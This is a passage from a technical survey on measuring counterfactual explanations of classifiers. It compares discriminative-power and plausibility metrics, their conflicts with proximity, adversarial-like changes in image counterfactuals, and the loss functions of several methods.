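Options A, B and C each give the applicant exactly the 3 points she lacks, which puts her right on the bank's threshold. A method that only minimises distance will always stop there, because going further adds distance without changing the decision. But a profile right on the threshold resembles those of many people the bank refuses, and may not show the applicant what separates them from the people it accepts. Researchers use discriminative power to detect this problem, but they give that name to two different measures, which conflict with proximity to different degrees.

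### Neighbour share

Stępka and colleagues score a counterfactual by the known cases around it:

neighbour share(x') = (1/k) Σ 1[b(x') = b(neighbourᵢ)]

The sum runs over the k training points nearest to x'. The term 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it isn't. To calculate the share for a loan, we find the k customers who most resemble x', run the bank's model on each, and count how many get the same decision as x'. If k is 10 and the model accepts 7 of them, the neighbour share is 0.7. (The paper's text at one point describes the neighbours as those of x instead of x'. This must be a slip, because every valid counterfactual for the same refused applicant would then get the same score.)

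A high share means that x' lies where the model usually gives the wanted decision. This helps someone who plans to follow the advice, because she is less likely to be refused the loan if she falls slightly short of the advised changes.

Some indirect evidence suggests that such a margin also helps when the bank changes its model. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, compared the closest counterfactuals with ones required to lie where real data occur. The counterfactuals supported by data were farther away but held up better across different models. However, the comparison doesn't test neighbour share itself, because the requirement is only that there are data around x', whatever decisions those neighbours get.

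### 1-NN accuracy

The other measure, from the DiCE paper, estimates how well a person who sees her own case and a few counterfactuals could guess the model's decisions for similar people. A one-nearest-neighbour (1-NN) classifier stands in for her. It gives each new case the class of the most similar example, and its only examples are x, labelled "refused", and the counterfactuals, labelled "accepted". The more often its predictions match the model's decisions near x, the better the counterfactuals show where the boundary lies. The DiCE paper calls this a best case of how a person might rationally extrapolate, and leaves a study with real people to future work.

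The DiCE paper draws its test cases at random, 1,000 from each of three spheres around x, with radii of 0.5, 1 and 2 MADs. The two classes are unevenly represented near x, so a classifier could look accurate by refusing everyone. The paper therefore mainly reports the F1 score for the accepted class, which combines precision (the share of the classifier's acceptances that are correct) and recall (the share of accepted points it finds). On Adult, a data set about incomes, four DiCE counterfactuals gave an F1 of 0.44 within the smallest sphere. LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to 5,000 samples around x, scored 0.19.

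Guidotti adapted this test for his benchmark under the name of discriminative power. It has three steps:

1. Find the k known cases nearest to x that the model puts in the same class as x, and the k nearest that it puts in a different class.
2. Train a 1-NN classifier on x and its counterfactuals.
3. Classify the 2k known cases and report how many of the answers match the model's decisions.

With equal numbers from both classes, a classifier that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

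Neighbour share depends only on x' and the cases around it, so a different applicant who received the same x' would get the same score. 1-NN accuracy depends on x, all its counterfactuals together, and the cases around x. Pawelczyk and colleagues distinguish between using counterfactuals to help people understand the model's boundary near their own case and using them to recommend what to change. 1-NN accuracy suits the first use, and neighbour share suits the second. *Ensemble of Counterfactual Explainers* (Guidotti and Ruggieri, 2021) uses the 1-NN formula and accordingly describes discriminative power as characterising the boundary close to x.

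### How much distance each measure costs

Suppose customers differ in only one feature and are spread evenly from −4 to 4, with 100 customers per unit. The model refuses everyone below 0 and accepts everyone above it. The applicant x is at −2, so her closest valid counterfactual is just above 0, just over 2 away.

With k = 100, the neighbours used to calculate neighbour share are the customers within 0.5 of x'. If x' is just past 0, about half of them are on the accepted side, so the share is about one half. As x' moves further past the boundary, the share rises steadily. It reaches 1 when x' is at 0.5, one neighbourhood radius past the boundary and 2.5 from x.

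For 1-NN accuracy, suppose all 800 customers serve as test cases. The classifier has a refused example at −2 and an accepted one at x', so its boundary is the midpoint between them. If x' is just past 0, the midpoint is −1, and the classifier wrongly accepts everyone between −1 and 0. These customers are a quarter of x's class and an eighth of all customers, so the accuracy is 87.5%. The midpoint reaches the true boundary only when x' is at 2, the mirror image of x, at a distance of 4.

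| Position of x' | Distance from x | Neighbour share | 1-NN accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| just past 0 | 2 | 50% | 87.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 100% | 90.6% |
| 1 | 3 | 100% | 93.8% |
| 2 | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 6 | 100% | 87.5% |

Past 2, the accuracy falls again because the classifier starts to reject people the model accepts. At 4, the accuracy is no higher than it is just past 0.

The same reasoning works for any applicant on the line. If she is at distance d from the boundary and the neighbourhood has radius r, her closest counterfactual is d away. A full neighbour share requires a distance of d + r, and a full 1-NN accuracy requires 2d. A full neighbour share therefore adds at most r to the distance, whereas full 1-NN accuracy can double it. Stępka and colleagues write that counterfactuals with high discriminative power are most likely far from the decision boundary. On evenly spread data,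 however, a counterfactual only has to be one radius past the boundary to get a full score on their measure, neighbour share.

Even when the extra distance is bounded, it can be large relative to the minimum for someone who narrowly missed approval. An applicant at −0.1 has a nearest counterfactual 0.1 away and a mirror image 0.2 away, but a counterfactual with a full neighbour share is 0.6 away, six times the minimum. On this line, a full neighbour share requires a greater distance than 1-NN accuracy does for anyone within 0.5 of the boundary.

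These results also depend on k, because Guidotti tests only the k nearest cases of each class. With k = 100, the refused test cases for the applicant at −2 lie between −2.5 and −1.5, and the accepted ones between 0 and 1. A midpoint of −1 separates them perfectly, so the closest counterfactual scores 100% and there is no conflict with proximity. For her, the conflict begins only when k exceeds 200, half of her class. For an applicant at −0.2, it begins when k exceeds about 20. Guidotti also uses k for the number of counterfactuals requested. If he means the same number, a method asked for three counterfactuals is tested on only six cases.

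For neighbour share, the size of the neighbourhood depends on how common accepted customers are. Suppose k is 20 and there are still 100 refused customers per unit, but only 10 accepted ones. Just past 0, the share is then about 0.09 instead of one half, and all 20 neighbours are accepted only once x' reaches 1. With 100 customers per unit on both sides, x' would only need to reach 0.1. Such uneven data may partly explain some very low scores in the experiments of Stępka and colleagues. On the Adult dataset, the two methods with the closest counterfactuals, CEM and Cadex, both average a share of only 0.17.

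Their results broadly show the expected conflict. Of the existing methods they compared, the one with the closest counterfactuals had the lowest or joint-lowest neighbour share on three of the four data sets, and the method of Wachter and colleagues had the most distant counterfactuals and the highest share on the same three. On the German credit data, these two methods had shares of 0.31 and 0.64. But those averages cover about 13 and 37 applicants out of 100, so some of the difference may come from which applicants each average includes.

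### The conflict with sparsity

Neighbour share doesn't always conflict with sparsity. If the applicant can cross the boundary by raising her income, she can often get well past it by raising her income further, which still changes only one feature. In an example from Adult, Stępka and colleagues' procedure picks a counterfactual for a 24-year-old man that changes only his capital gains, from 0 to 17,327. Its neighbour share seems to be 0.96. (The paper prints 0.11 for the share and 0.962 for plausibility, but these are probably swapped, since 0.11 is also the best plausibility value among the candidates.) This counterfactual is as sparse as possible, but over four times as far from the man as the closest candidate.

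The conflict appears when a feature can't change any further. In Guidotti's demonstration, removing the telephone was enough to get the 24-year-old applicant his loan, but that feature can't then change again. Suppose that this change puts an applicant half a point above the threshold, and that his nearest neighbours' scores are spread evenly over the 2 points on either side of his own. The model then accepts 62.5% of them. To reach a region where it accepts all of them, he needs another 1.5 points, which must come from changing a second feature.

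With 1-NN accuracy, the conflict doesn't depend on such limits. Suppose x and x' differ only in income. A new customer's debts, age and other features then don't affect which of the two she is nearer to, whether the distance is L1, L2 or the mixed distance that Guidotti uses. The classifier therefore sorts everyone by income alone, however much weight the model gives to debts. A person who hears only that she needs to earn $3,000 more might also wrongly conclude that only income matters, which is a good reason to measure this.

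If the model is linear and the distance is L2, a single counterfactual reproduces the whole boundary only if it is the mirror image of x, which changes every feature that influences the score. Several sparse counterfactuals can partly make up for the features that each one leaves unchanged. If one changes income and another changes debts, the classifier takes both into account. The DiCE paper found that scores rose quickly with the number of counterfactuals, and suggested that two may be enough for a reasonable idea of the data around x, at least on its four data sets.

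### Does discriminative power go with plausibility or against it?

Stępka and colleagues write that discriminative power favours dense areas dominated by the other class. Counterfactuals in dense areas are plausible, so discriminative power and plausibility should go together. In Guidotti's benchmark, however, methods with less plausible counterfactuals tended to have more discriminative power. The two papers measured different things, but this explains only part of the disagreement.

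Neighbour share depends on the decisions that the k nearest customers get, not on how far away those customers are, so a counterfactual can get a perfect share without lying in a dense area. If x' is at 100 on the line, its nearest neighbours are the customers just below 4. The model accepts all of them, so the share is 1, although no real customer is close to x'. A high density of accepted customers does still help, because x' then doesn't have to go as far past the boundary to get a high share.

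A high 1-NN accuracy doesn't require an implausible counterfactual either. On the evenly filled line, a counterfactual at 2 has perfect 1-NN accuracy and lies in the middle of the accepted customers, while one at 100 scores only 50%. But the mirror image can fall outside the data. If the accepted customers occupied only the range from 0 to 1, a counterfactual at 2 would lie beyond all of them and still be the only one with perfect 1-NN accuracy. A counterfactual at 0.5 would have a full neighbour share and be surrounded by real customers. On such data, the two definitions would produce the disagreement between the two papers.

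In the published results, plausibility and discriminative power don't reliably go together, even when discriminative power is measured as neighbour share. On the German credit data and on FICO, the method of Wachter and colleagues had the highest share and the worst plausibility of the existing methods that Stępka and colleagues compared. FACE, which returns real cases from well-populated areas, had the best plausibility on both data sets and a high share. Stępka and colleagues also report that proximity, plausibility and discriminative power were only weakly correlated in their preliminary experiments. That weak correlation is more consistent with their formula than with their remark about dense areas.

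Guidotti's finding may instead come from how many counterfactuals each method returns. In his benchmark, DiCE, CBCE (which copies changes from pairs of known cases) and a brute-force search return several counterfactuals and have high discriminative power. CEM, CEGP and the method of Wachter and colleagues return one and have the best plausibility. Guidotti suggests that a single counterfactual is less likely to be an outlier. A single counterfactual also gives the 1-NN classifier only one accepted example, so with L2 distance its boundary is straight, whereas several counterfactuals let the boundary bend around x. Returning more counterfactuals could therefore raise discriminative power and lower plausibility even if the two were otherwise unrelated.

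CEML, which returns a single counterfactual according to Guidotti and Ruggieri, did well on both measures. This result fits neither the explanation above nor a strict opposition between the measures.

Guidotti and Ruggieri provide a fairer comparison, because their ensemble also returns several counterfactuals. These were more plausible than those from DiCE and the brute-force search but had slightly less discriminative power, as Guidotti's finding would predict. But CBCE's counterfactuals were about as plausible as the ensemble's and had more discriminative power. The two papers use the same tabular data sets and list identical accuracies for the models, so their experiments probably overlap and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

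The scores are low, given that always giving the same answer would score 0.5. Guidotti reports a 1-NN accuracy between 0.54 and 0.65 for all but one of the methods that don't use optimisation, and describes this as in line with the others. On the line, even the closest counterfactual scored 87.5%, but real data have many features and irregular boundaries. Either the counterfactuals reveal little about the boundary, or a 1-NN classifier is too crude to show what they reveal. Either way, a ranking based on such small differences is weak evidence that discriminative power and plausibility are opposed in general.

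### When the model is wrong

Both measures use the model's own decisions as labels, not the customers' actual outcomes. A counterfactual can therefore get a perfect score in a region where the model is wrong. Suppose everyone below 0 on the line would default on a loan, but a faulty model accepts everyone above −1. A counterfactual at −0.5 then has a neighbour share of 1, since the model accepts all the customers within 0.5 of it, even though they would all default. For the applicant at −2, the mirror image is now at 0, and it has a perfect 1-NN accuracy under this model.

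Models in these benchmarks are often wrong. The neural network that Guidotti trained on COMPAS, a three-class task, classified only 61% of the test cases correctly. With a model like this, a defendant's counterfactual could have a neighbour share of 1 even if the model misclassified many of the neighbours.

How serious this is depends on what the explanation is for. A counterfactual explains what the model does, and a developer looking for mistakes wants to see where it goes wrong. If the labels were the true outcomes, an explanation that accurately described a faulty model would score badly because of the model's faults. An applicant also needs to know what this model accepts. But she may have made the changes for nothing if the bank corrects the model before she reapplies, and if it doesn't, she may get a loan she can't repay.

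One remedy is to count only neighbours that the model classifies correctly. In the example with the faulty model, none of the neighbours of the counterfactual at −0.5 would count. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe a group of methods that already look for counterfactuals close to correctly classified cases of the desired class, and the basic version of *NICE* chooses only among such cases. However, a bank learns whether someone repays only if it grants the loan. It can run its model on anyone, but it can't check whether the model is right about the people it refused.

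Even with the model's own labels, neighbour share can reveal a small error. Suppose the model is right everywhere except that it also accepts the customers between −1.1 and −1. A method that only minimises distance would move the applicant at −2 into this strip, because the strip is less than half as far from her as 0 is. With k = 100, only about 10 of her new neighbours would be in the strip and the model would refuse the rest, so the neighbour share would be about 0.1. The share no longer reveals the error when the region of wrongly accepted customers is wide enough to contain the whole neighbourhood.

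## Plausibility measures and the problem of tiny adversarial changes

That strip of wrongly accepted customers is an invented example, but image classifiers have many small regions like it, and a search for the smallest change tends to end in one. In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023), Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues trained a simple network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They then used the method of Wachter and colleagues to change an image of a nine so that the network would classify it as a seven. The changed image is almost indistinguishable from the original, yet the network gives it a very high probability of being a seven.

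Researchers call an input like this an adversarial example. The change flips the decision but is too slight for a person to notice or make sense of. The altered nine is valid and much closer to the original than a convincing seven would be, so it scores very well on validity and proximity together. But it doesn't show which strokes make the network classify an image as a seven.

Delzer and Bender (2026) argue in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that neural networks behave unpredictably on inputs unlike their training data, so a counterfactual that no longer resembles that data becomes an adversarial example. Plausibility measures all require the counterfactual x' to resemble the data in some way, but several of them still fail to exclude adversarial examples.

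### Distance and density

The simplest measure is the average distance from x' to its k nearest training points:

closeness(x') = (1/k) Σ d(x', neighbourᵢ)

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) uses L1 distance and k = 5, with lower values indicating greater plausibility. The measure detects a customer whose income is far above any in the data, but it can't detect a tiny change to a real case. If a real input x has a training point within distance r, and x' is only ε away from x, then x' has a training point within r + ε. When ε is imperceptible, x' is practically as plausible as x by this measure.

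Log-likelihood has the same weakness. The researcher fits a density model p̂ to the training data, for example with a normalising flow (a neural network that learns a probability density), and reports log p̂(x'), where higher is better. Unless the fitted density is very steep, this value barely changes between x and an imperceptibly different x'. It also depends on the units. Recording income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars lowers every log-likelihood by about 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000. The ranking of the counterfactuals stays the same, but results from papers that use different units may not be comparable.

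A better approach is to compare x' only with cases from the class it is supposed to belong to. Altmeyer and colleagues average its distance to a sample of such cases, so that one outlier can't make x' look plausible. The trust score, as Liedeker and colleagues calculate it, compares two distances:

trust(x') = d_other / d_pred

d_pred is the average distance from x' to the k nearest training cases of the class the model predicts for it. d_other is the same average for the nearest other class. A high score means that x' lies much closer to its predicted class than to any other.

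These measures give different results on the customers from the previous section, who are spread evenly from −4 to 4. Suppose that in the data everyone above 0 repaid and everyone below 0 defaulted, and that the model also wrongly accepts the customers between −1.1 and −1. The applicant is at −2. The trust scores use k = 3, and the density model fits the data exactly.

| Position of x' | Distance from x | Nearest customer | Nearest who repaid | Log-likelihood | Trust score |
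|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.1 (edge of the strip) | 0.9 | under 0.01 | 1.1 | −2.1 | 0.01 |
| just past 0 | 2 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | −2.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | −2.1 | over 200 |
| 100 | 102 | 96 | 96 | minus infinity | 1.04 |

The counterfactual in the strip scores as well as any other on distance to the nearest customer and on log-likelihood. Distance to the nearest customer who repaid reveals the problem, and so does the trust score. But the trust score is nearly the same for a counterfactual just past 0 and the absurd one at 100, because it compares distances without regard to their size. Combining it with one of the other measures would solve that.

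This works on a line because distance there reflects similarity. In images, two sevens written by different people can differ in far more pixels than a seven and a slightly altered copy of it, so a trust score calculated from pixels measures similarity poorly.

### Autoencoders and second classifiers

Van Looveren and Klaise replaced distance to the data with two scores based on autoencoders. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it, and it is most accurate on inputs like those it was trained on. Let p be the original class, q the target class, AE_p and AE_q autoencoders trained only on p and q respectively, and AE an autoencoder trained on all classes.

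IM1(x') = ‖x' − AE_q(x')‖² / (‖x' − AE_p(x')‖² + ε)

IM2(x') = ‖AE_q(x') − AE(x')‖² / (‖x'‖₁ + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Lower is better for both scores. A low IM1 means the target-class autoencoder reconstructs x' better than the original-class one. A low IM2 means the target-class autoencoder and the general one produce nearly the same reconstruction of x'.

A tiny change to x leaves IM1 close to its value for the unaltered x. That value should be bad because x belongs to p, but only if the two autoencoders have specialised enough to differ. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) demonstrates a stranger flaw in IM2. An almost completely black image gets a better IM2 than a recognisable eight, presumably because both autoencoders can easily reconstruct a nearly empty image.

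Hvilshøj and colleagues instead propose the oracle score, the share of counterfactuals that a separately trained classifier, the oracle, puts in the same class as the model does. They assume that adversarial changes exploit quirks of one model and won't work on another. Liedeker and colleagues use the same name for the product of the model's and the oracle's probabilities for the target class. A score of 0.5 might then mean that both probabilities are about 0.71, or that one is 1 and the other is 0.5.

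An oracle score is too high if an adversarial change also fools the oracle, and it may be too low if the model has a flaw that the oracle lacks. In Guidotti's demonstration, removing the telephone was enough to flip the network's decision. A second classifier that ignored telephones would still refuse the man, which would lower the oracle score of a counterfactual that correctly describes the network.

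### What happened on harder images

Hvilshøj and colleagues tested these scores on three methods:

- the gradient method of Wachter and colleagues, which tends to make small, unrealistic changes
- the method of Van Looveren and Klaise, which guides a similar search with an autoencoder
- their own earlier method, which uses a generative model and makes larger, more realistic changes

The first data set, FakeMNIST, is artificial. Each image shows a digit, but the label depends only on a few coloured pixels in the top-left corner. The generative method changed only those pixels and scored best on all the measures. This was an easy test, because the right change was also the smallest. The generative method had an average distance (L1 plus L2) of 6.8, against 11.6 and 47.4 for the other two methods.

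A proper counterfactual has to change many pixels on real digits and on CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity faces where the task was to add or remove makeup. Lower is better in every column here except the last.

| Data | Method | Distance | IM1 | IM2 × 100 | FID | Oracle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gradient | 16 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 50 | 73% |
| MNIST | Autoencoder-guided | 43 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 308 | 38% |
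| MNIST | Generative | 99 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 91 | 93% |
| CelebA-HQ | Gradient | 147 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 206 | 83% |
| CelebA-HQ | Autoencoder-guided | 344 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 484 | 33% |
| CelebA-HQ | Generative | 684 | 1.03 | 0.53 | 98 | 90% |

FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares two sets of images by the averages and covariances of a network's internal representations of them. Hvilshøj and colleagues used a smaller network than the usual one. On MNIST, FID gave better scores to the gradient method's barely altered digits than to the generative method's realistic ones, while on CelebA-HQ it gave better scores to the generative method. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) explains that FID scores can be too favourable because counterfactual images share most of their pixels with the originals, so the two sets look alike whatever the changes are.

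IM1 and IM2 worked on average for digits but not for faces. On CelebA-HQ, all three methods have nearly the same scores, and the gradient method scores slightly better. An autoencoder trained on faces with makeup probably reconstructs a face without makeup almost as well.

The oracle score always ranked the generative method first. But the gradient method still scored 83% on faces, so many of its adversarial-like changes also fooled a second network, at least one with the same architecture. The score is also fragile. Hvilshøj and colleagues rescaled the pixels of the same MNIST counterfactuals from between −0.5 and 0.5 to between 0 and 1, and retrained the evaluation models. The gradient method's oracle score fell from 73% to 48%.

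The rescaling affected IM2 even more, raising the generative method's score from 0.17 to 1.47. This is partly because MNIST images are mostly black, and a black pixel adds 0.5 to the formula's denominator on the old scale but nothing on the new one. A researcher who compared the autoencoder-guided method on the old scale (0.53) with the generative method on the new one would choose the wrong method. Hvilshøj and colleagues believe such differences help explain why two earlier papers report IM2 scores about ten times apart.

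Hvilshøj and colleagues judged by eye which counterfactuals were realistic, one of the three methods was their own, and that method explained a different kind of classifier than the other two did. Given these limits, the study provides stronger evidence that the measures can fail than it does for its ranking of the methods, because a nearly black image should not score better than a readable eight, whichever methods produced them.

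### Newer image models

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, instead train the second classifier to imitate the model being explained, starting from different random weights. If the model has a flaw, the copy should have it too, so the check no longer penalises counterfactuals for revealing the flaw. Of the counterfactuals that flip the model's prediction, the non-adversarial rate is the share that also flip the copy's prediction.

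Three of the methods they tested, ACE, DiME and FastDiME, use a diffusion model to keep the search among realistic images. Their own method, SCE, does this too, but searches on a smoothed copy of the classifier. The task was to alter an image of a face so that the classifier's prediction changed from smiling to serious, or the reverse. In a harder version, a copyright tag in the corner of the image correlates with smiling, so the classifier learns to rely on it. Each cell gives the percentage of attempts that flipped the classifier's prediction, then the percentage of those that also flipped the copy's prediction.

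| Method | Faces, ResNet-18 | Faces with tag, ResNet-18 | Faces with tag, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 99 / 98 | 34 / 56 | 59 / 55 |
| DiME | 100 / 91 | 89 / 12 | 90 / 16 |
| FastDiME | 100 / 78 | 58 / 15 | 75 / 11 |
| SCE | 81 / 93 | 94 / 100 | 67 / 64 |

On the ordinary faces, most flips carry over to the copy. With the tag, DiME still flips about nine images in ten, but only about one flip in seven carries over, and the newer transformer architecture makes little difference. A generator that produces realistic images can evidently still make adversarial changes. SCE does better, though a method that searches on one copy of the classifier has an advantage when the test uses another.

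A later paper with the same first author, *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026), points out that this check can fail too, because some adversarial patterns fool every classifier trained on the same data, and no measure based on a second classifier can detect them. A method that returned the same typical image of the target class for every input would also get a perfect score. In the paper's hair-colour test, 96.5% of SCE's flips carried over to the copy, against 82.7% for the paper's new method, DiDAE. But in a random sample of faces, SCE often flipped the classifier's prediction by adding masks and textures that no real face has.

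They therefore prefer a measure called Gain. A teacher, either a person or a more reliable model, labels the counterfactuals, and the classifier trains on them. Gain is the share of the classifier's remaining error on balanced, real test images that this training removes. Training on adversarial patterns should not improve the classifier. DiDAE had a higher Gain than SCE on hair colour (35.5% against 23.4%) but a lower one on a synthetic data set of coloured squares (77.0% against 90.6%). Gain suits developers, who can retrain a model, but it depends on the teacher, and a few good counterfactuals may be enough for a high score on easy data.

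The same paper tests classifiers built on DINOv3, a large pretrained vision model. DiDAE changes one component of an image's internal representation at a time and then renders the result as an image. In a classifier for fireboats, changing one component appeared to flip the decision for 309 images. Only 4 of those flips persisted in the rendered images and passed a check that the intended component had changed. Adversarial-like changes thus remain a problem with recent image models. These experiments provide little evidence about text, which Bender and colleagues leave to future work.

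### Does plausibility have to be built in?

In *Benchmarking Counterfactual Algorithms for XAI*, Moreira, Chou and colleagues (2022) ran four methods (DiCE, Growing Spheres, a prototype-guided method and that of Wachter and colleagues) on five tabular data sets, including COMPAS and the German credit data. They used these methods to explain a decision tree, a random forest and a neural network, and found that the type of model made no significant difference. Growing Spheres had the best proximity and sparsity, but they judged DiCE best overall because it satisfies plausibility, and they advised against using the method of Wachter and colleagues at all.

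They claim more broadly that if a method doesn't ensure plausibility while generating counterfactuals, current measures can't evaluate it reliably. They recommend also inspecting the counterfactuals by hand, for instance by comparing the paths that x and x' take through a decision tree.

Good proximity proves little when x' may be nonsense. Building plausibility into the method seems to help, but it isn't sufficient. When Bender and colleagues removed the diffusion model from SCE, the share of flips that carried over to the copy fell from 96% to 41% on the coloured squares. But DiME has a diffusion model and still did badly with the tag, and the autoencoder-guided method had the lowest oracle scores on both digits and faces.

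A method can produce plausible counterfactuals without a plausibility term in its loss. A nearest-neighbour lookup has no loss function, and it returns real customers. In Guidotti's benchmark, the counterfactuals from the method of Wachter and colleagues were among the most plausible, perhaps because a small change to a real person leaves someone who still looks real. An evaluator can measure the plausibility of x' however a method produced it, and should do so especially when the method's loss already contains a plausibility term, since that term may reward the wrong thing.

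### Plausible to people or faithful to the model

Altmeyer and colleagues object to putting plausibility first. They also turned their nine into a seven with REVISE, a method that searches through a generative model trained on the digits. The result looks much more like a seven than the nearly unchanged nine does. But the generative model has learned what sevens look like, so the image may reflect that model more than the classifier.

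They therefore distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. A counterfactual is plausible if it could have come from the real distribution of the target class, p(x | y'). It is faithful if it could have come from p_θ(x | y'), the distribution that the classifier, with parameters θ, has learned for that class. These distributions are nearly the same if the classifier has learned the class well. Otherwise, a faithful counterfactual should look wrong, because it reflects what the classifier has learned.

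Unfaithfulness is the average distance between x' and a set of samples generated from the classifier itself. Each sample starts as a random input and is repeatedly nudged in the direction that raises the classifier's score for the target class, with a little noise added each time. This requires the classifier's gradients, so it doesn't work on a true black box, and it again requires choosing a distance.

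A counterfactual that Bender and colleagues found shows why a developer might want an implausible result. A classifier built on DINOv3 separates freight cars from passenger cars in photographs, but labels some images of empty railway track as freight cars. A measure of distance to real photographs of freight cars would probably penalise an image of empty track because it contains no car. Yet the developer can learn from it that the classifier relies on the tracks. Retraining with counterfactuals of this kind raised the average accuracy across groups of test images from 96.4% to 97.2%. Bender and colleagues had argued in 2025 that correctly revealing what the model uses matters more than image quality.

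This defence works well for the empty track but poorly for the nearly invisible change to the nine. That change is true of the model in the sense that the model does classify the altered image as a seven, but every valid counterfactual is true in that sense. A developer can learn from it that the classifier is fragile, but not which feature to fix. A loan applicant can't use an implausible counterfactual, however faithful, unless she wants to contest the model itself.

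### Uncertainty instead of distance

*Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* proposes deriving plausibility from the model's uncertainty about x'. It warns that using the same flawed distance to both find and evaluate counterfactuals can give highly misleading results.

The proposal applies to models made up of several networks, h₁ to h_z, each of which gives probabilities for the classes. H is the entropy of a set of probabilities. For a yes/no decision, H is 1 when the probabilities are 50/50 and 0 when one answer is certain.

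- total uncertainty = H(average of the hᵢ(x'))
- aleatoric uncertainty = average of the H(hᵢ(x'))
- epistemic uncertainty = total − aleatoric

Suppose two networks both give the applicant a 50% chance of approval. The total uncertainty is 1, the aleatoric part is 1 and the epistemic part is 0. This happens where the classes overlap, so that similar applicants could be either approved or rejected. Now suppose one network gives her a 100% chance and the other gives her 0%. The average is still 50%, so the total is still 1, but the aleatoric part is 0 and the epistemic part is 1. Such disagreement is typical where there is little data.

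Low epistemic uncertainty is used as a measure of plausibility, and low aleatoric uncertainty as a measure of discriminative power. A change that exploits a quirk of one network in the ensemble should make that network disagree with the others, which raises epistemic uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty therefore works somewhat like an oracle score with many oracles, and it should miss an adversarial pattern that fools all the networks.

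The measure also depends on the kind of model. A linear model's confidence rises with distance from its boundary, even where there are no data. The predictions of an ensemble of linear models would therefore almost all agree on the counterfactual at 100, so it would score as highly plausible. If a bank's model reveals only its decisions, nobody outside the bank can calculate any of these quantities.

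The paper tests the idea on nine tabular data sets with an ensemble of 20 neural networks and compares two versions of its own method with Growing Spheres, DiCE, FACE and CLUE. The version that uses only uncertainty did well on validity and discriminative power but poorly on plausibility, which the paper measured by distance. Adding distance to the method markedly improved its plausibility but somewhat reduced its validity and discriminative power. The paper also tuned FACE, CLUE and its own method for their average score on the evaluation measures, which makes the comparison with Growing Spheres and DiCE less fair.

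The poor plausibility score may mean that low epistemic uncertainty is a bad indicator of plausibility, or that distance is a bad test of it. The experiment can't show which, because it uses distance to judge a measure proposed as a replacement for distance. Distance is also still needed to measure proximity. The paper's attempt to express closeness to x through uncertainty alone, by looking for points near the decision boundary, produced results far from x, since a point can be close to the boundary without being close to x.

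## How optimisation-based methods build a measure into their loss

Researchers who use optimisation-based methods normally judge a counterfactual by the same distance they used to find it. Stępka and colleagues write that the vast majority of methods optimise only one or two measures, usually as a weighted sum in the loss. When researchers score the results on those measures, they partly test whether the search worked and only partly whether the explanations are good.

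### Four loss functions

Wachter and colleagues minimise

λ(f(x') − y')² + d(x, x')

Here f(x') is the model's score for x', y' is the target score, and d is the MAD-scaled L1 distance. The weight λ sets how much the gap between score and target counts relative to distance.

Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, proposed CEM, the contrastive explanations method. Its counterfactual part looks for something whose addition would change the decision, such as the stroke that turns a 4 into a 9. It minimises

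c · max(s₀(x') − s₁(x'), −κ) + β‖x' − x‖₁ + ‖x' − x‖₂² + γ‖x' − AE(x')‖₂²

Here s₀ is the model's score for the original class, and s₁ is its highest score for any other class. The first term stops falling once the new class leads by the margin κ. The next two terms add up the absolute changes and the squared changes, which together are called an elastic net. The last term is the error an autoencoder makes when it reconstructs x'.

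Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, keep all these terms and add one more:

θ‖ENC(x') − proto‖₂²

ENC is the half of the autoencoder that compresses an input. For each class other than that of x, the method takes the K training cases in that class nearest to x and averages their compressed forms to get a prototype. It then uses the nearest prototype, so the term pulls x' towards typical members of the prototype's class.

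DiCE searches for k counterfactuals c₁ to cₖ at once and minimises

(1/k) Σ max(0, 1 − z · logit(f(cᵢ))) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

The logit is the model's output before it becomes a probability, and z is 1 or −1 depending on which decision the person wants. K is a matrix with entries 1/(1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)). Its determinant is 0 if two counterfactuals are identical and approaches 1 as they all move apart. For two counterfactuals at distance D from each other, it is 1 − 1/(1 + D)², which is 0.75 when D is 1 and about 0.94 when D is 3.

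The table matches the terms to the measures they resemble. The last column lists what each original paper reported about its own counterfactuals.

| Method | Validity | Proximity and sparsity | Plausibility | Diversity | Measures reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | squared gap to target score | MAD-scaled L1 | none | none | none, only individual examples |
| CEM | lead of the old class over the new | elastic net | autoencoder error | none | validity, agreement with experts |
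| Prototype-guided | same as CEM | elastic net | autoencoder error, distance to prototype | none | IM1, IM2, elastic net, search time, a statistical test of fit to the class |
| DiCE | shortfall of the logit | L1 for numbers, mismatches for categories | none | determinant | validity, proximity, sparsity, diversity, 1-NN accuracy |

None of these losses counts the changed features directly. A gradient search can't minimise such a count, because a slight change to x' usually leaves it the same, so the L1 terms serve as a substitute. CEM and the prototype-guided method help these terms reduce the number of changed features by shrinking every change towards zero after each step and setting the smallest ones to exactly zero.

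### What the weight decides

Suppose the applicant starts at 0 on a line, the model's score for any point equals its position, and the bank grants the loan from a score of 0.5 upwards. With a target score of 1, the loss of Wachter and colleagues is λ(x' − 1)² + |x'|. Between 0 and 1 its slope is 2λ(x' − 1) + 1, so the loss is smallest at

x' = 1 − 1/(2λ)

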